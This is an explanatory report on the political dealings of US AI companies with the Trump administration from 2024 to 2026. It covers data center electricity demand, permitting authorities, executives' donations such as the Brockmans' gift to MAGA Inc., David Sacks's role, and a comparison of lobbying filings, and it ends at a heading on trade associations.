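# AI Companies and the Trump Administration: Political Alignment, Lobbying, and Energy and Infrastructure Policy

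## How AI companies deal with the US government, and why they need so much power

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in the United States need things that governments control, such as permits for data centers, connections to a regulated power grid and licenses to export chips. Since 2024 they have spent heavily on lobbyists and election campaigns. Their leaders have also made their case to the White House, first under Joe Biden and then under Donald Trump, whose second term began in January 2025. They have raised issues including electricity, AI safety law, trade with China and military contracts. Electricity comes up often because a single large data center, a site full of computers that train and run AI models, can use as much power as a city.

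### The companies and what they want

Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which has been part of the rocket maker SpaceX since February 2026. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that all these companies depend on.

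The labs put many of their requests in writing in March 2025, when the new administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, compared the submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a range of other organizations. It found that they shared the themes of energy and infrastructure, export controls, and preemption (federal law overriding state law). The companies don't always want the same policies on these themes, though, and they disagree particularly on chip exports.

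OpenAI (2025) sent its recommendations to the White House science office on March 13. McKay's *OpenAI Pushes for ‘Freedom to Innovate’ in U.S. AI Action Plan* groups them into four areas: preemption of state AI laws, copyright reform, infrastructure investment, and export controls. Copyright is included because musicians, artists and publishers have sued AI companies for training models on their work. By October, the emphasis was on energy. In a letter to the same office, OpenAI (2025) called state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to building energy infrastructure for AI and welcomed an Energy Department move to streamline them.

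Google also wants power, but its lobbying filings disclose less. In *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, Larreal, Dayak and Lozada reviewed lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2025 and found that Google's main filing mentioned data centers only once, in reference to foreign ones. The company did lobby on the electricity grid. Meta builds at a similar scale and needs much the same permits and grid rules.

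Anthropic shares the interest in energy and has argued for tight limits on selling advanced chips to China. In 2026 it got into a dispute with the Defense Department over military use of its models, so since then it has wanted relief from government action as well as help. xAI's interests are hard to separate from those of SpaceX, which sells launches and satellite service to federal agencies, or from those of Musk, a former Trump adviser.

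Nvidia's most distinctive request is for permission to sell its advanced AI chips in China, a very large market. The US government restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips. The Trump administration has approved the sale of some sophisticated ones in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

AI companies' demand for electricity predates the second Trump administration. In September 2024 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and the presidents of Google and Microsoft met senior Biden officials and energy companies at the White House. Insurance Journal reported that they discussed permitting, workforce, power demand and the economic effects of data centers. OpenAI was already planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on American infrastructure. The companies had therefore raised data center permitting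 with the Biden administration before the Trump administration took it up. The overlap between their requests and Trump's policy is weak evidence that they caused the policy.

### How much electricity

A data center's size is usually stated as power, the rate at which it can draw electricity. What it consumes over a year is energy. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW data center that runs at full power all year uses

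1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

The average American household used 865 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025). That is 10,380 kilowatt-hours a year, so the data center's 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours would supply about 844,000 homes, or roughly one in every 170 of the 143.1 million residential customers listed in the agency's *Number of Ultimate Customers Served by Sector, by Provider*. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, uses a figure of 800,000 homes for a site of this size.

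The calculation assumes that the gigawatt is the average load, but companies often announce a different figure, such as the load the computer hall could carry or the size of the grid connection the developer has requested. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts the average use of grid connections at around 50 percent, because operators keep capacity in reserve for failures and maintenance. On that basis, a site with a 1 GW connection would use about 4.4 TWh a year, as much as some 422,000 homes, and adding up announced gigawatts as if they were consumption would give a total about twice too high.

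Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent. That is as much as 74 of the 1 GW data centers in the calculation above would use if they ran continuously. If data centers used 50 percent of their grid capacity on average, they would need 148 GW of grid connections.

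The team builds these figures from the bottom up. It uses shipments of servers and AI chips to work out how many machines are switched on in a given year, multiplies that number by their average power draw, and then adds storage, networking and cooling. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, especially those about inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. If inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle than the central case assumes, the 2030 figure rises by 133 TWh to 782 TWh. That increase is more than two-thirds of what all US data centers used in 2024. The full range runs from 521 TWh, with every low assumption combined, to 843 TWh, with every high one.

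The totals cover AI as well as the ordinary servers behind websites, email and business software. In the central case, data centers account for 33 percent of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030, so most of the growth comes from other uses. A more serious limitation is that the projection leaves out any change in regulation or in the supply of grid power. It roughly estimates how much electricity the chips will use if their owners can get it, and a large part of the companies' lobbying is about getting it.

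Forecasts have also risen quickly. At the time of the September 2024 meeting, EPRI's high forecast for 2030 was 9 percent of US electricity. Its high forecast is now 17 percent.

### Who decides in Washington

Approving a data center involves several agencies. Trump's July 2025 permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), assigns tasks to most of the departments an AI company is likely to deal with. Congress and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) have powers of their own.

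| Federal body | What it decides for AI companies |
|---|---|
| White House | Sets the administration's policy, often by executive order, and signs or vetoes bills |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (the White House science office) | Advises the president on AI policy and gathers companies' views on it |
| Commerce Department | Licenses exports of advanced chips; leads on federal financial support for large data center projects |
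| Energy Department | Offers sites on its own land; can propose rules for FERC to consider |
| Interior Department | Authorizes building on the public land it manages; shares responsibility for endangered species reviews |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Writes air, water and waste rules for data centers and the power plants that serve them |
| FERC | Regulates interstate transmission of electricity and wholesale power markets |
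| Defense Department | Buys AI systems; leases land on military bases |
| Congress | Passes laws, including any that override state AI laws; controls spending; investigates companies and agencies |

FERC, an independent commission, is probably the least familiar of these, and it may matter most for electricity. Its authority covers only part of the power system. According to Resources for the Future's *FERC 101*, it does not typically approve new transmission lines or choose sites for power plants. It does regulate what transmission owners may charge and how they recover their costs, which affects how much transmission gets built. NASEO, the association of state energy officials, traces this division between federal and state authority to the Federal Power Act of 1935.

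The boundary between federal and state authority still mostly holds. FERC ordered six regional grid operators to address their terms for serving very large power users, but it expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over how those users connect, according to the law firm White & Case. State regulators had objected to an earlier Energy Department proposal that might have gone further.

### What states and towns decide

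A company with the president's full support still depends on state and local officials who do not answer to him. If it wants to build a 1 GW data center on private farmland, the county or town usually decides whether zoning allows it. If the site needs a new transmission line, state and local authorities normally have to approve the route. The state's public utility commission regulates retail electricity rates, so it has a large say in whether the data center or the utility's other customers pay for new equipment.

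Larreal and colleagues cite a count by Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local disputes over data centers, showing that local opposition blocked tens of billions of dollars of investment in them in 2025. It is less certain whether anger over data centers also affected national elections. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy*, name the spread of data centers as one cause of the Democrats' midterm victory, along with high prices and corruption. The Associated Press report *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (MPR News, 2026) attributes the result to prices, corruption and the Iran war, and omits data centers. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if some voters blamed data centers for their electricity bills.

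States also write laws about AI itself. A federal statute can preempt, or displace, those laws by setting a national standard or simply by forbidding states to regulate. An executive order generally cannot do that alone. Preemption matters to the companies because states are considering so many proposals. State legislatures had more than 781 AI bills pending in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Most bills never become law, so the count is a better measure of the companies' worries than of the rules they face.

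### Lobbying and election money

Registered lobbying is paid contact with federal officials that companies and lobbying firms must report each quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The reports give a sum of money and a list of issues, but Bloomberg Government notes that lobbying firms do not have to divide their income among the issues. OpenAI's filings for late 2025 mention data centers, small business competitiveness and cloud computing, but do not show how much the company spent on each. Some paid advice is not reported at all. TurbineOne, a defense AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its AI messaging, but the fees are private because Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it.

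A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It has to disclose its donors. Two examples are MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and Leading the Future, which the AI industry funds. A dark money group is an organization, often a nonprofit, that spends on politics without naming its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's reports list the group but not the people behind it. Executives' gifts to Trump's inauguration and to the rebuilding of the White House East Wing are a separate channel.

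### From September 2024 to November 2026

The White House held a meeting on AI and power on September 12, 2024. Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. On January 21, OpenAI and its partners joined Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. The labs submitted their requests for the AI Action Plan in March. On July 23, Trump released the plan and signed a permitting order that revoked Biden's order. Technology executives dined with Trump at the White House on September 4, and in October the Energy Department asked FERC to address how large power users connect to the grid. A bipartisan agreement followed in January 2026 on who should pay for data centers' power in PJM, the grid region that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast into the Midwest. In March, companies made non-binding promises to pay for their own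 power in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Six AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, on September 29, 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3.

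## Where company leaders stand and whom they fund

Of the seven executives who matter most in these dealings, only Elon Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024. The other six are Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Most of them moved toward Trump after he won. Some spent their own money, some their companies' money, and some mainly made appearances and praised him.

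### From the 2024 campaign to 2026

Musk spent more than $250 million in 2024 to help elect Trump and other Republicans, then led Trump's government efficiency effort. In June 2025 he broke with Trump over the administration's tax and spending bill, but he kept giving to Republican groups. Schouten reported in *Trump's super PAC in powerful financial position* that Musk gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, on June 27. The same day, three days before the feud resumed, he gave $5 million to each of two super PACs that work to keep Republican majorities in the House and Senate.

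In 2025 Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees, the most of any publicly known individual donor, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. He returned to the White House for a dinner in November. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris, a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky.

Altman had donated to Democrats for years. After the election he gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration, and on January 21, 2025 he joined Trump to announce Stargate. The next day he wrote on X that watching Trump more carefully had changed his view of the president. That September he attended a White House gathering of technology executives, according to a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to both men.

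By 2026 Altman was also talking to people well outside the administration. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) describes his discussion of public ownership of AI with Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of the Senate. A month later, Semafor reported that Altman was due to brief Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on OpenAI's latest model. On July 9 Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before releasing its newest models to the public, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

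Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse a presidential candidate in 2024. Meta had suspended Trump's accounts after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Both companies had angered Trump and wanted to improve relations with him, according to The New York Times' *Donor List Suggests Scale of Trump’s Pay-for-Access Operation* (2025). In January 2025 Meta also agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspensions.

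Google followed a similar path more quietly. The company gave $1 million to the inauguration, and Pichai sat near the Trump family at the ceremony, as Zuckerberg and Musk did. He praised the administration's AI Action Plan at the White House dinner on September 4, 2025. Later that month YouTube, which Google owns, settled Trump's lawsuit against it for $24.5 million, of which $22 million was to go toward the new White House ballroom.

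The list of ballroom donors that the White House released in October 2025 includes Google and Meta but gives no amounts. Trump has put the cost at $400 million, all from private donors, and the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) calls the financing "far from transparent". Money from the YouTube settlement also goes toward the ballroom, though a settlement isn't quite a gift, since it gets the company out of a lawsuit.

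Nvidia, too, gave $1 million to the inauguration. Huang had little public history with either party, but his praise for Trump has been among the warmest from any chief executive. In July 2025 he called Trump America's unique advantage in AI. Nvidia was also asking Trump for permission to sell advanced chips in China.

Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024 and has kept the most distance from the administration. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation that OpenAI and Google wanted. Anthropic still worked with the government, signing a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July and offering its products to all three branches for $1 in August. After a public quarrel with the White House that fall, Amodei published a post stressing how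 much Anthropic cooperated with the administration. The dispute over military use of its models followed a few months later.

### The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc.

In September 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. His largest federal contribution before then was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016.

News reports disagree on whether the $25 million was the couple's total or the amount each gave. In *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million*, Lake (2026) wrote that each gave $25 million, citing the Brennan Center. In its own analysis, the Brennan Center says they gave $25 million together.

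The election filings show that the smaller total, $25 million, is correct. They list $12.5 million from Greg Brockman and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman on the same day, according to Lubin's *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*. The New York Times read the filing the same way, as quoted in Raw Story's *Banker's daughter floods MAGA PAC with millions*.

The fundraising figures also suggest that the Brockmans gave $25 million in total, not $25 million each. MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million in the second half of 2025, and Schouten, in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, reported that their gift made up nearly a quarter of it. A total of $25 million would be 24.5 percent of $102 million, while $50 million would be 49 percent. Later gifts support the same conclusion. When Miriam Adelson gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in May 2026, she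 tied only Diane Hendricks for the largest individual donation in its history, according to The Badger Project's *Hendricks gave $25M to MAGA Inc., her largest recorded political donation ever* (2026). If the Brockmans had each given $25 million, four donors would have tied.

Some reports, such as Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), wrongly credit the whole $25 million to Greg Brockman. That figure is his household's total.

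The purpose of the money is harder to establish. Trump cannot run again, and MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for July shows only $12.5 million in spending since January and $403 million in cash at the end of the month. So ten months after the Brockmans gave, their $25 million had probably paid for very little campaigning. The super PAC could still have spent heavily in the fall, but a donor who mainly wanted to win elections had quicker ways to do it. NOTUS suggests that such gifts could serve two purposes, helping Republicans in the midterms and endearing the donors to Trump.

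Brockman says the gifts serve OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits everyone. In a post on X on December 31, 2025, he praised Trump's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and said that the country had to work closely with the people building AI. In an interview with Wired the following February, he said that AI would be the most impactful thing humanity had ever created and that making it benefit everyone mattered most. Gizmodo, summarizing the interview, wrote that Brockman sees himself as an apolitical founder who wants government support for an unpopular technology.

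This explanation would apply to a gift to almost any politician friendly to AI, so it does little to explain why he chose MAGA Inc., though there is no particular reason to doubt that he believes it. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's position that the gifts have nothing to do with the company.

### Whose money, and whose policy

OpenAI's staff have pressed hardest on that last point. Their recorded complaints are mostly about the Brockmans' other large commitment, to the AI industry super PAC Leading the Future, and some of OpenAI's own policy positions. At a tense meeting in May 2026, employees asked Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's connection to the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he really disliked much of what he had heard about the group.

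Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favors stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, so the revolt was narrower than the total suggests. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable.

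OpenAI responded on June 1 in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It also said that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal and that no outside group spoke for OpenAI.

Taken at face value, that leaves three separate things:

- **A leader's personal gift**, such as the Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc. or Altman's $1 million to the inauguration.
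- **A company gift**, such as the $1 million that Meta gave to the inauguration, or the $20 million that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.
- **A company policy position**, such as OpenAI's request in March 2025 for federal preemption of state AI laws.

A company's political donations are easily confused with those of its leaders. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic", along with executives and investors, have given more than $180 million to industry super PACs and dark money groups. Anthropic has made such gifts, but OpenAI had said four months earlier that it had made no gifts to super PACs. Read literally, the sentence attributes to OpenAI money that, as far as the public record shows, came from its president.

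Brockman's political donations are a poor guide to OpenAI's policy positions. Leading the Future, which he helped fund, spent millions of dollars to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Yet by early summer 2026, OpenAI was presenting the act as a possible standard for federal law and had endorsed a strong AI safety bill in Illinois.

OpenAI and Leading the Future are less separate than OpenAI's statement suggests. Lehane gave advice while the group was being set up. Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, told Transformer by text message in May 2026 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that OpenAI has given money to either group.

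Leamer's messages are good evidence of how one insider understood the arrangement but much weaker evidence of a payment. He may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI paid. Even if the denial is accurate, the group's own staff seem to have had trouble distinguishing Brockman's money from OpenAI's, and members of Congress are unlikely to do better. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, which campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that top executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company".

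### David Sacks

For most of the period, the administration's main contact with these executives was David Sacks, a venture capitalist, former chief operating officer of PayPal, co-host of the *All-In* podcast and close friend of Musk. Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar on December 5, 2024, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*.

Sacks held the job part-time as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of government work in any 12 months but let him keep working in the private sector. The arrangement drew complaints about conflicts of interest. Bose reports for Reuters that Sacks oversaw a loosening of Biden-era restrictions on AI chip shipments to China, a change Nvidia wanted.

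Sacks also became the administration's chief critic of Anthropic. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He believed the company was exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

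David Sacks stepped down as White House AI and crypto czar on March 26, 2026, saying that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) notes that people had already been asking how he could still hold a 130-day job more than a year after his appointment. He could do so partly because the limit counts days worked, not days since his appointment.

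Sacks remained an adviser to Trump. The day before, Trump had named the first members of his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Sacks and Michael Kratsios as co-chairs. The council can only make recommendations, but it covers more than AI, and Sacks said he would keep helping with Trump's AI policy framework. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Zuckerberg, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen among the members, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Altman and Musk were absent.

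Sacks formally moved from running White House AI policy to advising on it, but he seems to have lost less influence than that change suggests. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, still describes him as Trump's top adviser on AI. He told the network that worry about the technology was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested the same week that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for AI reform. The headline of Basu (2026), *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, named the president's policy after Sacks's podcast.

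### Why they align with Trump

People offer four explanations for the leaders' political positions and donations: they agree with Trump, want access to him, fear him, or want to stay on good terms with both parties. All four can be true of the same person, but they lead to different predictions, and no single explanation fits all seven executives.

If **shared belief** explains leaders' support for Trump, they should back him where his policies match what they already wanted and say so when they disagree. Some evidence supports this. Brockman argued for minimal regulation before he gave money to anyone on this scale, and the labs were pressing for faster data center construction while Biden was still president. Anthropic also fits, since it disagrees with the administration about AI safety law and has said so even though this has done it some harm.

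Altman announced his change of mind about Trump two days after the inauguration. Brockman held his views for years without making a large donation, then made one after the candidate who shared them had taken office. Their beliefs may explain which politicians they like, but they don't explain the timing of the money.

If company leaders donate to gain access, we would expect them to give to whoever holds power, and donors to get more meetings and appointments than non-donors. The first prediction looks right. MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early 2026, five times the previous record for a president's super PACs in the year after an election, and 96 percent of it came in gifts of $1 million or more. In one case outside AI, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur gave MAGA Inc. $1 million and then had a private dinner with Trump to discuss cryptocurrency, according to New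 York Times reporting that The Badger Project cites.

It is less clear that large gifts secure access to the administration. Six months after the Brockmans' gift, Trump filled his technology council without anyone from OpenAI. He also left out Musk, who had given far more. Andreessen got a seat after giving MAGA Inc. $3 million in the first half of 2025, so the size of a gift alone doesn't determine who gets one. Semafor reports that Anthropic joined OpenAI and Google in 2026 in giving the administration feedback on its draft process for reviewing advanced models, even though the government had banned Anthropic's tools that February. Frontier labs seem to get some access simply because the government needs to talk to them. Large gifts might still improve the quality of that access, but the public record of meetings and appointments wouldn't show it.

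If company leaders want **protection from retaliation**, the companies Trump has attacked should be the keenest to make peace. Meta is the clearest case, with a settlement and an inaugural gift within weeks of each other. Amodei's conciliatory post after the row with Sacks also fits. Musk does not fit. SpaceX's dependence on federal contracts gave him as much to lose as anyone, yet he resumed his attacks on the president three days after giving $5 million to the president's super PAC. Anthropic is harder to interpret. A company that put protection from the government first would have given way over military use of its models, and Anthropic did not. Still, what happened to it afterward gives every other company a reason to be careful.

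The remaining explanation is **hedging between parties**, which would produce contacts and spending on both sides. Anthropic does this most visibly. It has hired in-house lobbyists who worked for Democrats and for Republicans, and it pays outside firms aligned with each party. Sacks complained only about the former Biden officials. Altman's meeting with Sanders also looks like hedging, although an hour-long conversation is a much smaller commitment than the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. The large personal donations don't fit this explanation. No Democratic counterpart to the Brockmans' gift is known, and Musk's giving since 2024 has gone overwhelmingly to Republicans.

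I therefore think Meta and Google were motivated by some mixture of fear and a desire for access, and that Anthropic disagreed with the administration but hedged. Brockman's motive is the hardest to identify, because he could have written the same check out of belief or to gain access. His giving after the 2026 midterms should help distinguish the two. A donor who wants access has a good reason to switch parties when power changes hands, unlike one who gave because he agreed with Trump.

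## Registered lobbying: what the filings show

Greg Brockman gives his own money, but OpenAI pays its lobbyists and must report that spending every quarter. Such reports are the most regular public record of what AI companies do in Washington, though a company can comply with the law while disclosing very little about what it asked for.

### How a report works

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client or employer and, over a three-month period, spends at least 20 percent of their work for that client or employer on lobbying. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying.

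Each registrant then has 20 days after the end of a quarter to file a report. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers October to December 2025, follows the usual steps:

1. **Money.** A lobbying firm enters its income from the client. A company that lobbies for itself enters its expenses, as a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. OpenAI entered $890,000.
2. **Issue areas.** The company picks three-letter codes for broad subjects and fills in a page for each. OpenAI picked computer industry, copyright, and science and technology.
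3. **Specific issues.** The company describes what it lobbied on in its own words. The Act asks for bill numbers and specific executive actions as far as practicable.
4. **Who it contacted.** Each page lists the House, the Senate and any agencies. OpenAI listed both chambers on every page, the White House on two, and the Commerce and Labor Departments on one.
5. **Lobbyists.** Each page names the people who did the work, and new lobbyists add their past senior government jobs. OpenAI named four people.

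Companies don't have to state their position on the form, so supporters and opponents of a bill can file identical reports. They report one total amount for all issues, and name the agencies they lobbied but not the officials. Chief executives rarely reach the threshold of spending a fifth of their time on lobbying, so they aren't normally listed as lobbyists even when they meet cabinet secretaries. Comments that answer an agency's public request, such as the labs' submissions on the AI Action Plan, don't count as lobbying contacts.

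The totals also exclude advertising and most other public relations. They cover only federal lobbying, as Fortune (2026) points out, although technology companies also spend heavily on state and local politics. A small exception is that companies may calculate their expenses under tax-law definitions, which include some state lobbying and appeals to the public. Anthropic uses the Act's own, narrower definitions.

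### Spending from 2024 to 2026

Meta spends the most by a wide margin. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spend much less, but their spending has grown much faster.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | $26.3M | $7.1M | $6.0M | $5.9M |
| Amazon | – | $17.9M | $4.4M | $4.4M | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | about $14.8M | $16.6M | $4.1M | $5.3M | – |
| Microsoft | about $10.3M | $10.1M | $2.6M | about $3.0M | – |
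| Nvidia | $0.6–0.7M | $4.9M | $1.3M | $1.25M | – |
| Anthropic | under $0.8M | $3.1M | $1.56M | $1.97M | – |
| OpenAI | about $1.8M | $3.0M | $1.02M | $1.2M | – |

A dash means that the sources give no comparable sum for that period. Most of the second-quarter figures come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The first-quarter list comes from Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies. The 2025 sums for Meta, Amazon and Nvidia come from Bloomberg's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Meta's third-quarter figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

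The 2024 figures are calculated from published growth rates. For example, Raw Story reports Issue One's finding that Alphabet spent $16.62 million in 2025, 12 percent more than the year before, which implies about $14.8 million in 2024. The OpenAI figure is based on Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, which puts the company's spending at just under $3 million in 2025, up roughly 70 percent.

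Food & Water Watch, a group that opposes new data centers, found in *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) that Anthropic spent 494 percent more on lobbying in its first five quarters under Trump than in the previous five under Biden. Anthropic spent about $4.7 million in the later period, which implies just under $0.8 million in the earlier one, which included all of 2024. Part of the percentage increase comes from starting at almost nothing, because Anthropic registered its own lobbyists only in March 2024, nearly two quarters into the earlier period.

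Estimates of Google's lobbying spending differ. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $3.57 million for the second quarter, while Issue One reports $5.3 million, probably because it includes more of Alphabet's registered companies. The choice of source also affects whether Google's spending appears to have risen. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly what it spent in earlier years. Issue One's figures total $9.4 million for the same six months.

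A similar problem affects the best available third-quarter figure for the labs. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million. POGO probably added the reports that outside firms filed for the same clients. A company's own total should already include what it pays those firms, so this method would count some of the money twice. The 61 percent growth may still be about right if POGO counted the same way in both years.

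Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that by mid-2026 Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia and almost as much as Oracle. Anthropic and OpenAI together still spent only about half as much as Meta.

### One OpenAI filing and one Anthropic filing

OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025 and Anthropic's for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) differ mainly in how much detail they give.

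| Subject | OpenAI, October–December 2025 | Anthropic, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Not mentioned | AI energy infrastructure; funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission |
| Permitting | Not mentioned | "Supply Chain, Interconnection, Permitting" |
| Data centers | Not named; closest is "cloud computing and infrastructure" | Not named; closest are the energy and permitting items |
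| Procurement | Not mentioned | AI and Defense Department procurement, supply-chain risk, acceptable use policy |
| Safety rules | Not named; only "artificial intelligence" in general | AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards"; AI reliability |

OpenAI's report doesn't name a bill or mention energy, although the company wrote to the White House science office about energy in October, the first month of the quarter. The report's term "infrastructure" might cover power plants, or only servers. Other filings for OpenAI from the same period, presumably by outside firms, do mention data centers.

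The wording of OpenAI's lobbying filings has barely changed as its spending has risen. The Revolving Door Project lists the company's lobbying subjects for the first quarter of 2026 as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. Axios found much the same list in the second quarter, when OpenAI spent a record $1.2 million and the government delayed the release of the company's latest model.

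ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that in an earlier engagement, lobbyists for OpenAI named four bills, including the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024. OpenAI could therefore give considerably more detail than it does in its own recent reports.

Anthropic's report is more informative. It names bills on export controls, children's online safety and the economy, and it lists the subjects of the company's dispute with the Defense Department, but it doesn't give Anthropic's position on any of them. It also repeats nearly the same text under three issue codes, so the defense page includes the Census Bureau's budget. The number of times a subject appears is therefore a poor measure of how hard Anthropic lobbied on it. The report doesn't list the Defense Department among the bodies contacted, even on the defense page, which lists only Congress and the White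 House.

One new Anthropic lobbyist, Benjamin Merkel, had been Biden's liaison to the Senate. Another, Justin Maturo, had worked at the Defense Department and for several Democratic members of the House.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the next quarter has a separate page for energy, which lists three lobbyists and contacts in both chambers of Congress. The words "interconnection" and "permitting" no longer appear. Anthropic may have stopped lobbying on them or included them under "energy infrastructure". The company also added the Commerce and Treasury Departments to the contacts it listed, and two Senate bills on military AI to the issues.

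### Trade associations and outside firms

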